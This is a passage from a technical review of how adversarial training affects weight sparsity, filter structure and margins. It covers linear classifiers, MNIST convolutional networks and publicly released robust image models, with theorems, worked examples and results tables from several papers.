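- Otherwise, the group's weights move away from zero at an average rate of at most ḡ′(a − ε). Here a is the average strength of the group's features, with a minus sign for any feature whose weight has the wrong sign. Both averages give larger weights more influence. The bound becomes exact as the group's weights approach zero.

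A group with average strength below ε must therefore shrink. A group with average strength above ε is certain to grow only while its weights are small. Weights that have the wrong sign on average shrink at a rate of at least ḡ′(|a| + ε), so the attack speeds up a correction that standard training would make anyway. These effects are largest early in training, when the model makes many errors and ḡ′ is high.

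The theorem describes one expected step, not the final solution, which Chalasani and colleagues considered much harder to analyse. But it does imply that if the expected loss has a minimum, the weight there is exactly zero for any feature that is weaker than ε and independent of the others given the label, as long as ḡ′ is positive. At a minimum, the expected step for every nonzero weight must be zero, and the theorem shows that a nonzero weight on such a feature would have a nonzero expected step.

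The independence condition matters because a feature can be useful without being related to the label. Let n be noise that equals +1 or −1 at random, and let the two features be x₁ = 0.5y + n and x₂ = n. The second feature has strength zero, but the weights (1, −1) cancel the noise and give a score of 0.5y, which an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 can change by at most 0.2. Without x₂, the model is wrong half the time, because the sign of x₁ is the sign of the noise. Adversarial training keeps a large weight on x₂ here, even though its strength is below ε.

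### Mushrooms and spam

Chalasani and colleagues tested the prediction with logistic regression on two public datasets. Mushroom contains about 8,100 mushrooms labeled edible or not, each with 22 categorical attributes encoded as 120 zero-or-one inputs. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, each with 57 numerical attributes. On each dataset, they trained a standard model, an adversarial model with ε = 0.1, and a standard model with an ℓ1 penalty of strength 0.02, all for 30 passes through the training data.

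They measured the sparsity of attributions instead of weights. An attribution is a feature's share of the change in the model's output between a baseline input u and the actual input x. They computed attributions with Integrated Gradients, which in a one-layer model makes feature i's share proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), so weights near zero produce attributions near zero. The table gives the average increase in the Gini index of the attributions and the loss of clean accuracy, both relative to the standard model.

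| Dataset | Training | Increase in Gini index | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Adversarial | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Mushroom | ℓ1 penalty | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Spambase | ℓ1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Both methods made the attributions sparser. Several attributes that strongly influenced the standard Mushroom model had almost no influence on the adversarial one, and the adversarial Spambase model relied on far fewer attributes than the standard one. The increase in sparsity was smaller on Mushroom, possibly because at most 22 of the 120 inputs are nonzero for any mushroom. With a baseline of zeros, the standard model's attributions therefore already have a Gini index above 0.8.

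Chalasani and colleagues also varied ε and the strength of the penalty, and concluded that adversarial training gives the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity on these datasets. The settings in the table show little advantage. The two methods tie on Mushroom, and on Spambase the adversarial model gains 0.02 in sparsity but loses 0.8 points of accuracy. They did find a clear advantage in image networks, where the sparsity of attributions no longer follows from the sparsity of weights.

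For a linear model, the formulas suggest a near-tie between adversarial training and an ℓ1 penalty. An ℓ1 penalty of strength λ pulls every weight toward zero at the constant rate λ, while adversarial training pulls it at the rate εḡ′. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the two rates are equal when the model gives the wrong label an average probability of 0.2 on attacked examples. As the model improves, the adversarial pull weakens while the ℓ1 pull stays constant. This difference becomes important when a model can classify every attacked training example correctly.

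### When the weights grow forever

A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier labels every training example correctly. Multiplying that classifier's weights by 10 makes every score ten times larger and the logistic loss smaller, so no finite weights minimize the loss. During standard training with gradient descent, the norm of the weight vector w grows without limit, while its direction, w/‖w‖, converges to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin. This margin is the Euclidean distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. A support vector machine, an older classifier, computes the same direction.

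Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, asked what an attack changes. The answer depends on whether ε is above or below the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on the data, measured in the attacker's norm. Above it, no classifier can get every attacked example right. The adversarial loss then has a single finite minimum, and the same weights minimize the standard loss plus some multiple of the dual norm. Below it, the adversarial loss can still approach zero, and the weights grow forever as in standard training. Li and colleagues proved that their direction approaches the solution of

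$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\Big(\min_i\, y_i\,w^\top x_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\Big)$$

This is the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin when every training point is replaced by a ball of radius ε in the attacker's norm. Equivalently, it minimizes a weighted sum of the ℓ2 norm and the dual norm among all weights that give every unaltered example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Li and colleagues therefore call it the maximum mixed-norm margin classifier. Their proof uses the exponential loss, exp(−y(w·x)), and exact worst-case perturbations. They approximate ℓ∞ attacks with smoother ones.

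The effect appears in a training set of two points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. Both give yx = (2, 1), so the two features have strengths 2 and 1. If training starts from zero weights, the first perturbation doesn't change the score, and the first step goes along (2, 1), as in standard training. After that, as long as both weights are positive, every step under an ℓ∞ attack is a multiple of (2 − ε, 1 − ε).

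For ε below 1, both weights keep growing and their direction tends to (2 − ε, 1 − ε). At ε = 1, the second weight stops changing while the first grows, and for ε between 1 and 2, the second weight falls back to around zero. In both cases the direction tends to (1, 0). For ε above 2, both weights return to zero. Regression on the single input (2, 1) gave zero weights above the same radius.

| Radius ε | Limiting direction | Effective sparsity (lower is sparser) | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin |
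|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | (2, 1) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.26 | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| 0.9 | (1.1, 0.1) | 1.09 | 1.92 | 2.08 |
| 1 to below 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

As ε grows, the classifier becomes sparser and harder to fool with an ℓ∞ attack, but easier to fool with an ℓ2 attack. Each weight ends up proportional to its feature's strength minus ε, or at zero if that difference is negative, as the formula for a single step suggests. The weights match this formula exactly because the two examples always have the same loss. With more varied data, the examples closest to the boundary mostly determine the direction of the weight vector.

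### The same direction with much larger weights

Training against an ℓ2 attack does not change the direction that the weights converge to. The attack lowers the margin of every weight vector of length 1 by the same ε, so the vector with the largest margin stays the same. In the example, the weights converge to the direction of (2, 1) for every ε below √5 ≈ 2.24.

The size of the weights does change. With very small gradient steps starting from zero, the ℓ2 norm of the weights in the example after training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) is

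$$\frac{\log\big(1+(\sqrt5-\varepsilon)^2\,t\big)}{\sqrt5-\varepsilon}$$

At t = 10,000 the weight norm is 4.8 for standard training and 43 for ℓ2 training with ε at 95% of the margin. At t = 10 standard training has the larger norm, 1.8 against 1.1. The attack shrinks each early step, but it also keeps the loss from vanishing, so the steps keep increasing the norm for much longer. Two models whose weights point in the same direction make the same predictions on every input, but their weight norms can differ ninefold.

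Li and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment on four points, with ε set to 95% of the margin and 25,000 training steps. The weight norm grew much faster under ℓ2 training than under standard training, even though ℓ2 training used a tenth of the learning rate. The direction also settled sooner. The number of steps needed to bring it within a small distance δ of its limit grows exponentially in 1/δ under standard training, but only as about 1/δ² under ℓ2 training. The published version of the work, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2020), states more clearly that this speed-up requires choosing ε to suit the number of steps, closer to the margin for longer runs.

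In linear regression, the attack acts as a penalty that keeps the weights small. But in separable classification without weight decay, the norm of the weights depends mostly on when training stops, so only their direction is useful for comparing models.

### The optimizer also selects the direction

Gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm, which is why that norm appears in Li and colleagues' result even when the attack is ℓ∞. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to a family of optimizers called steepest descent. Each optimizer in the family takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, and the norm used to measure length determines which optimizer it is. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and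 the ℓ∞ norm gives sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

For very small steps and any radius that leaves the data separable, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the weights approach the classifier that is smallest in the optimizer's norm among those giving every attacked example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. The optimizer and the attack thus each contribute a norm, and the attack's share grows with ε. In the two-point example, the three optimizers give these values for the second weight as a fraction of the first:

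| Optimizer | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sign gradient descent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Standard training with coordinate descent gives a sparser classifier here than ℓ∞ adversarial training with gradient descent at ε = 0.9. With sign gradient descent, adversarial training doesn't change the classifier's direction until ε reaches 1. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that all the optimizers reach the same classifier at the largest radius for which the data remain separable.

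The choice of optimizer can greatly reduce robust accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues bounded the robust test error of a classifier that fits all the attacked training data. The part of the bound that comes from an ℓ∞ attack is proportional to ε‖w\*‖₁ for solutions with a small ℓ1 norm and to ε√d‖w\*‖₂ for solutions with a small ℓ2 norm, where w\* is the true labelling rule and d is the number of features. These quantities are 4ε and about 45ε if the rule gives a weight of 1 to only four of 512 features, but both are 512ε if it gives a weight of 1 to all of them.

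In simulations with a four-feature rule, coordinate descent generalized better than gradient descent in standard training, and the attack widened the difference. When the rule used all the features and most entries in each input were nonzero, the two optimizers generalized about equally in standard training. Under attack, with few training examples, the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy was over 20 points larger for gradient descent. The bounds didn't predict such a large difference, so they explain only part of it. When the rule used all the features but each input had only a few nonzero entries, coordinate descent lost its advantage.

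Changing how a model stores its weights can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. A diagonal linear network computes w·x like any linear classifier, but it stores each weight as a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and trains u and v. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ, so large entries grow fastest. Tsilivis and colleagues showed that gradient descent on u and v favours a small ℓ1 norm of w, although they proved convergence only to a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum. In the simulations, diagonal networks and linear models trained by coordinate descent both had much smaller robust gaps than linear models trained by gradient descent.

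### Choosing the penalty directly

An explicit penalty on the weights gives more control over their direction than the choice of optimizer does. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated the test error of ℓ∞ training with a penalty of λΣ|wᵢ|ʳ for different powers r, using the best λ for each r. They assumed independent normal features and let the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. Simulations with 1,000 features agreed with the calculation.

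An ℓ1 penalty (r = 1) beat an ℓ2 penalty (r = 2) when examples were scarce and ε was large. With as many examples as features, the best power r moved smoothly from 2 toward 1 as ε grew, so at intermediate values of ε the best penalty was neither ℓ1 nor ℓ2.

Vilucchio and colleagues split the robust error into ordinary errors and boundary errors, which are inputs that the model labels correctly until the attacker alters them. With scarce data, the ℓ1 penalty's advantage came from fewer boundary errors. The case of independent features with variance 1 shows why. The score w·x then has a standard deviation of ‖w‖₂, and an ℓ∞ attack can move it by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, called the effective sparsity, is 31.6 for 1,000 equal weights and 3.2 for ten equal weights with the rest at zero. A sparse classifier can therefore have a lower robust error even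 if it makes as many mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### What carries over to deep networks

The theory extends furthest for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases or skip connections have this property. For standard training, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proved that once such a network fits its data, its weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the ℓ2 norm of all the weights while giving every example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. In a linear model it is the optimum, but in a deep network it may be far from optimal.

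Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the counterpart for adversarial training, in which the attacked examples must reach the score of 1. The theorem, as Tsilivis and colleagues restate it, requires that the adversarial loss fall to zero and that rescaling the network's weights not change the worst perturbation. For deep linear networks, Lyu and Zhu showed that the product of the weight matrices tends to the maximum-margin direction of the unattacked data. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for ℓ2 attacks, but it can't hold for every ℓ∞ attack, because the direction depends on ε even in the one-layer example above.

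The adversarial requirement is stricter than the standard one, so the smallest weight norm that satisfies it is at least as large. In the two-point example, the ℓ2 norm needed for a score of 1 is 0.45 without an attack and 0.91 under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.9. For a deep network, this comparison holds between the best solutions to the two problems, and training may not reach either.

Maximizing this margin also doesn't make a deep network robust, because the margin measures scores relative to the size of the weights, not relative to distances between inputs. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes datasets that a two-layer ReLU network can classify robustly, but on which every KKT point of the standard problem is a two-layer ReLU network that small perturbations can fool.

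The optimizer matters in deep networks too. In *Flavors of Margin*, Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) proved that in standard training, each steepest-descent method approaches a KKT point of a margin problem in its own norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar results for Adam and Muon.

It is hard to predict which optimizer gives the more robust network. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2. Both gradient descent and sign gradient descent reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent averaged 4.11 points higher on test images. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and its lead grew with larger attack radii and fewer training images.

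## Small digit-recognition networks that become sparse

The theory for linear models predicts that ℓ∞ adversarial training will drive many weights to zero. Early evidence that this also happens in neural networks came mostly from MNIST, whose digit images have only 28×28 greyscale pixels. Networks for this task are small enough for researchers to look at most of their weights directly.

### Three filters out of 32

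Mądry and colleagues inspected three MNIST networks with the same architecture. Each had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. One network had standard training. The other two had ℓ∞ adversarial training with a radius of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and differed from each other only in their random starting weights.

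On this dataset, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images only slightly, from 99.2% with standard training to 98.8%. Standard training reached only 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training reached 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points.

In the standard network, the first-layer filters all looked much the same. Both adversarially trained networks used only three of their 32 first-layer filters, and each of those three had a single nonzero weight. Their second-layer weights were also fairly sparse and spanned a much wider range of values than the standard network's. Only the second-layer weights connected to the three working filters affected the output.

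The output-layer weights were similar in all three networks, but the biases (the constants added to each digit's score) were not. In both robust networks, the biases were far from uniform across digits and followed nearly the same pattern. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily.

Mądry and colleagues also trained a series of networks, each twice the size of the one before. The smallest had two filters in the first layer, four in the second and 64 fully connected units. Under PGD training, the small networks predicted the same digit for every image, although standard training could make them accurate. They were smaller than the full-sized network in every layer, so their failure doesn't show whether its 29 unused filters had helped it during training.

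### How a threshold blocks an attack

A filter with one nonzero weight multiplies the whole image by a constant α, without combining neighbouring pixels. The network then adds a bias −β and applies a ReLU, so each pixel value x becomes ReLU(αx − β) and the filter acts as a threshold. The table shows the effect of an attack with ε = 0.3 when α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Original pixel | Output without attack | Possible outputs under attack |
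|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1 (white) | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, which is below the threshold, so the output stays at zero. A white pixel can drop only to 0.7, which still gives a positive output. The attacker can switch the output between zero and a positive value only at grey pixels, and MNIST has few of them. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a histogram of MNIST pixel values, which cluster around 0 and 1.

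Thresholding works much less well if the filter has many nonzero weights. Suppose a 5×5 filter has 25 weights of 0.2. On an all-black patch, the attacker can raise its output from 0 to 25 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 1.5 by adding 0.3 to every pixel. A pen stroke that makes five of the 25 pixels white raises the output only to 1, so any threshold high enough to block the attack would also erase the stroke. With a single weight of 1, a white pixel gives an output of 1 and the attack adds at most 0.3, so a threshold between the two can block the attack without erasing the stroke.

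With one threshold, an attacker can still change the output for white pixels, but combining two thresholds can prevent this. The combination 5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6) is 0 for pixel values up to 0.4 and 1 for values of 0.6 or more, so an attack with ε = 0.3 can't change the output for black or white pixels. The three working filters had different thresholds, so the second layer could compute something like this. Doing so would require large weights of opposite sign, which might explain the wide range of second-layer weights, although Mądry and colleagues did not test this. The wider range could also come from a different scaling between the two layers, which would not affect what the network computes.

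Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), however, reports that a standard MNIST network becomes highly robust if a preprocessing step rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. The results may differ because rounding protects both white and black pixels, which a single threshold does not.

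### The filters appear only under ℓ∞ training

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained the same architecture separately against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. An ℓ1 attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Many first-layer filters in the ℓ∞-trained network had one large weight and 24 close to zero. Neither of the other two networks had such filters. The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered images and under the strongest combination of attacks in each norm.

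| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2 attacks, ε = 2 | ℓ1 attacks, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| ℓ2 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% |
| ℓ1 | 99.3% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% |

The difference between the norms agrees with the linear theory, in which only ℓ∞ attacks penalize the ℓ1 norm of the weights. There is also a simpler reason, which is that no threshold between black and white can block an attack that turns black pixels completely white. An ℓ2 attack with radius 2 can do this to four pixels, and an ℓ1 attack with radius 10 can do it to ten.

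Thresholds can make a network look robust to ℓ2 attacks when it isn't. Mądry and colleagues found that their ℓ∞-trained network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks even at a radius of 4.5. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced this kind of result to the thresholding filters, which they also found in their own ℓ∞-trained network. While a pixel is below the threshold, small changes to it don't affect the output, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate to PGD that a larger change would help. Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained network had 68.8% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels.

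Tramèr and Boneh also found that their ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. Training with ℓ1 and ℓ2 PGD could therefore have reached a lower loss by learning to threshold, but it did not. The networks it produced were much more robust than the ℓ∞-trained network to attacks that don't rely on gradients.

Maini and colleagues then trained networks against all three attacks together. With their own method, some attack step sizes produced fewer one-weight thresholding filters and better accuracy under gradient-free attacks. But they found no consistent relation between the number of these filters and a network's performance, and some networks with more of them withstood gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer. The number of these filters is therefore a poor measure of robustness, even on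 MNIST.

### Sparser and lower-rank weight matrices

Langenberg and colleagues measured effective sparsity, for which a lower value means sparser weights, and effective rank, which is lower when the rows of a weight matrix are more redundant. They used two networks:

- A fully connected network for MNIST, with five hidden layers of 20 units each.
- A convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. It had two convolutional layers with 32 filters of size 3×3, then two fully connected layers.

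They trained both against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.05, a sixth of the radius that Mądry and colleagues used. Attacks this small still changed a standard network's answer on nearly every image it had classified correctly.

In the fully connected network, adversarial training lowered effective sparsity and effective rank in some layers. The largest drop was in the input layer, a 20×784 matrix with one weight for each pair of hidden unit and pixel. Pictures of this matrix looked like noise after standard training but showed clear, strongly correlated patterns after adversarial training. In the convolutional network, effective sparsity fell substantially in both convolutional layers. Effective rank fell slightly in the second convolutional layer, and PGD training lowered it more than FGSM training did.

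Thresholding probably doesn't explain why the fully connected network becomes sparse. Its hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent, which has no flat region at zero, and each input unit combines all 784 pixels. A theorem that Langenberg and colleagues prove for linear classifiers suggests another explanation. If all the data lie in a subspace, the part of the weight vector outside that subspace has no effect on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can exploit it. For example, if the second of two pixels is always 0, the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, 0) give the same score to every unaltered image. An ℓ∞ attack can change that score by up to 1.5ε with the first weights but only ε with the second. According to the theorem, removing the part outside the subspace leaves clean accuracy unchanged and cannot reduce robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, provided this doesn't raise the effective sparsity of the weights.

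MNIST has many pixels like the second one in this example, because the edges of the image are almost always black. The gradient for an input weight is proportional to its pixel's value, so standard training without weight decay leaves the weights on edge pixels close to their random starting values, which would look like noise. During adversarial training, the attack makes these pixels nonzero, so gradient descent can shrink the weights that the attack exploits. Langenberg and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the overall effect was weaker in the convolutional network. Convolutional filters slide across the whole image, so none of their weights depends only on edge pixels.

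### Imposing sparsity and low rank without an attack

If a network is robust because its weights are sparse and low-rank, penalizing the weights directly should give the same robustness. Langenberg and colleagues tested this by training on unaltered images with an ℓ1 penalty on selected weight matrices, to make them sparse, and a nuclear-norm penalty, to lower their rank. In the fully connected network, the penalties in the table applied to the input layer. In the convolutional network, the ℓ1 penalty applied to both convolutional layers and the nuclear-norm penalty only to the second.

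| Network | Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 95.08% |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 96.89% |
| | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01 | 95.27% |
| | Nuclear-norm penalty of 0.01 | 96.81% |
| | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.03 | 93.27% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 90.41% |
| | Adversarial (PGD) | 86.40% |
| | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01 | 89.17% |
| | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05 | 86.23% |
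| | ℓ1 penalty of 0.01, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.5 | 83.99% |

Langenberg and colleagues plotted the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified images whose predicted label changes under attack, but did not tabulate robust accuracy. The penalties lowered this ratio substantially in both networks. In the convolutional network, a stronger nuclear-norm penalty gave more robustness. In the fully connected network, penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the product of all the weight matrices increased robustness further. If the network were linear, this norm would determine its vulnerability to ℓ∞ attacks.

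None of the penalties made a network as robust as adversarial training did. On Fashion-MNIST, the network with the strongest penalty was less robust than the adversarially trained one and 2.4 points less accurate on unaltered images. Langenberg and colleagues concluded that sparsity and low rank do not fully explain why adversarial training works.

Even the partial success is hard to interpret. The ℓ1 penalty on the input layer also lowered that layer's effective rank, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of sparsity and rank. Both penalties also shrink the weights, which by itself tends to make a network less sensitive to its input, so some of the added robustness may have nothing to do with sparsity or rank. A better test would hold the size of the weights fixed while varying their sparsity.

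### Why sparse weights make a network easier to verify

PGD can miss a perturbation that changes the network's answer for a given image, but an exact verifier can prove that no such perturbation exists within the radius. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) used a verifier that converts the network into a system of linear constraints. Each weight that is exactly zero removes a variable from a constraint, which makes the system faster to solve.

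ReLUs cause most of the difficulty in verification. If the attacker can switch a ReLU between zero and a positive value, the verifier may have to check both cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of such ReLUs. A thresholding filter should also help here. With ReLU(x − 0.4) and ε = 0.3, the ReLU is always off for a black pixel and always on for a white one, so the verifier has only one case to check for each.

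Xiao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and added two methods to make its weights sparser. The table shows the share of test images for which the verifier proved robustness within a time limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Images proved robust | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| With an ℓ1 penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
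| With an ℓ1 penalty and weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |

The time limit was one hour per image for adversarial training alone and two minutes for the others. Only 100 images were tested for adversarial training alone. Its average of 2,970 seconds is close to the one-hour limit, so the 19% figure is low mostly because proofs didn't finish, not because attacks succeeded.

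Xiao and colleagues observed that adversarial training already made many layers sparser, but not enough for efficient verification. Part of the reason is probably that many weights were close to zero but not exactly zero. A weight of 0.0005 has almost no effect on the network's output, but the verifier still has to include it. Setting such weights to zero roughly halved the solving time and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.01 points. The extra sparsity from both methods together lowered it by 0.18 points, so on MNIST a network can lose many of its weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

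### The same networks on harder images

In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) found that the filters of small convolutional networks looked sparser after ℓ∞ adversarial training than after standard training on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence that the effect extends beyond digits. For the traffic signs and CIFAR-10, they displayed five first-layer filters and sixteen second-layer filters from each network and judged sparsity by eye. The CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers, with 75.4% clean accuracy after standard training and 73.0% after adversarial training at a radius of 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius.

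Several features of MNIST make sparse, robust solutions unusually easy to find. Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 protects an MNIST network, but *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* reports that it does not work well on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values carry information. Networks for MNIST also need far fewer weights than those for CIFAR-10. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) reports high clean and robust accuracy for adversarially trained MNIST networks that keep only 1% to 5% of their weights. Verification is also harder on CIFAR-10. With the same kinds of sparsity methods and ε = 8/255, Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network withstood PGD on 31.28% of test images, but the verifier could prove robustness for only 7.09%.

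Larger networks do not clearly become sparse the way small MNIST networks do. Lunk and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training makes input gradients sparser on CIFAR-10, but a network can have sparse gradients without sparse weights. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) found that 71 public robust models had less sparse filters than their standard counterparts, although the first layer still formed filters that partly remove perturbations.

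## Filters in 71 publicly released robust image models

Gavrikov and Keuper took their 71 robust models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The models use 13 architectures and contain about 616 million 3×3 filters. For comparison, they also obtained a model with standard training for each architecture. The robust models had fewer near-zero filters than the standard ones, whereas adversarial training produces more of them in small MNIST networks.

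### Three measures of a layer's filters

A convolutional layer turns one stack of images (its input channels) into another (its output channels). Each pair of an input and an output channel has its own 3×3 filter, so a layer with 64 of each has 4,096 filters. The 64 filters that feed one output channel form a filter bank.

Gavrikov and Keuper call a filter sparse if, ignoring signs, none of its weights exceeds 1/100 of the largest weight in the layer. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, all nine weights in a sparse filter lie within 0.005 of zero. The threshold scales with the layer, so multiplying the whole layer by a constant doesn't change the share of sparse filters. Because all of a filter's weights must be near zero, the robust MNIST filters with a single nonzero weight would not count as sparse, but the 29 unused filters beside them would.

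The second measure, variance entropy, describes how varied the remaining filters are. Each filter becomes a row of nine numbers, and principal component analysis finds the nine perpendicular directions along which the rows vary most. If aᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the variance entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i\log_{10}a_i$$

The entropy of the filters' variance is 0 if they vary along only one direction, and log₁₀ 9 ≈ 0.954 if they vary equally along all nine. Random, untrained filters have values near the maximum, so a very high value is a bad sign too.

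The third measure, orthogonality, compares whole filter banks. Gavrikov and Keuper scale each bank to length 1, take the absolute cosine of the angle between every pair of banks, and subtract the average from 1. If two of three banks are parallel and the third is perpendicular to both, the score is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67.

Random banks also score high on orthogonality, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The expected score for a random bank is about 0.85 with 27 weights, as in a first layer with three colour channels, and 0.97 with 576 weights, as in a layer with 64 input channels. Scores can therefore rise with depth just because deeper layers have more channels. Comparing the same layer in two models with the same architecture avoids this.

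### Fuller and more varied filters

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the share of sparse filters in standard models varied widely from layer to layer. Robust models had fewer sparse filters and less variation, although the first layer and, on CIFAR-10, the deepest layers were exceptions. Variance entropy fell with depth in both groups, but later and less steeply in robust models. Orthogonality rose with depth in robust models until the last tenth of the network, while in standard models it eventually began to fall.

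Gavrikov and Keuper also removed sparse filters, scaled each remaining filter so that its largest weight was 1, and pooled the filters from all models in each group. The nine principal directions were almost the same in both groups, but the first accounted for 67% of the variance in standard models and only 39% in robust ones. Putting all nine shares into the entropy formula gives about 0.52 for standard models and 0.75 for robust ones.

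These results conflict with Langenberg and colleagues' finding that adversarial training slightly lowered the effective rank of a convolutional layer on Fashion-MNIST, because making filters of equal length more orthogonal tends to raise effective rank.

The theory for linear models covers weights that multiply the input directly, where the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε. Inside a deep network, the earlier layers determine how large the perturbation is when it reaches a filter, so the theory doesn't determine which result to expect.

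Gavrikov and Keuper compared the two groups on each dataset by describing every filter by its position along the nine directions and measuring how far the distributions of these positions differed. They used a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, and gave more weight to directions that explain more variance. The divergence was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. For scale, if only the sign of a position mattered and half of the standard filters had positive positions, a divergence of 0.55 would mean that about 84% of the robust filters had positive positions, and 0.01 would mean about 55%.

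Retraining a model with a different random seed also changes its filters. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) applied a similar measure to CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. The divergence stayed below 0.0006 for a small residual network but reached 0.026 for MobileNetV2, a compact architecture. The CIFAR-10 difference between robust and standard models is more than 20 times that maximum. The ImageNet difference is small enough that a change of seed could produce it in some architectures, although pooling many models should average out much of this noise.

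### The first and last layers

The divergence was large in the first layer, low through much of the network, and high again near the end. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it peaked in the last fifth of the network. On ImageNet, it peaked between 70% and 80% of the way through and was minimal after that.

Gavrikov and Keuper saw the usual mixture of filters in the first layer of a standard wide residual network. In nearly all the robust models, many first-layer filters just computed a weighted sum of the colour channels at a single pixel. Such a filter can act as a threshold when followed by a ReLU, as in the MNIST networks. Gavrikov and Keuper plotted the difference in outputs between an ordinary image of a cat and its attacked version. Some filters had removed the perturbation from the cat, and others had removed it from the background.

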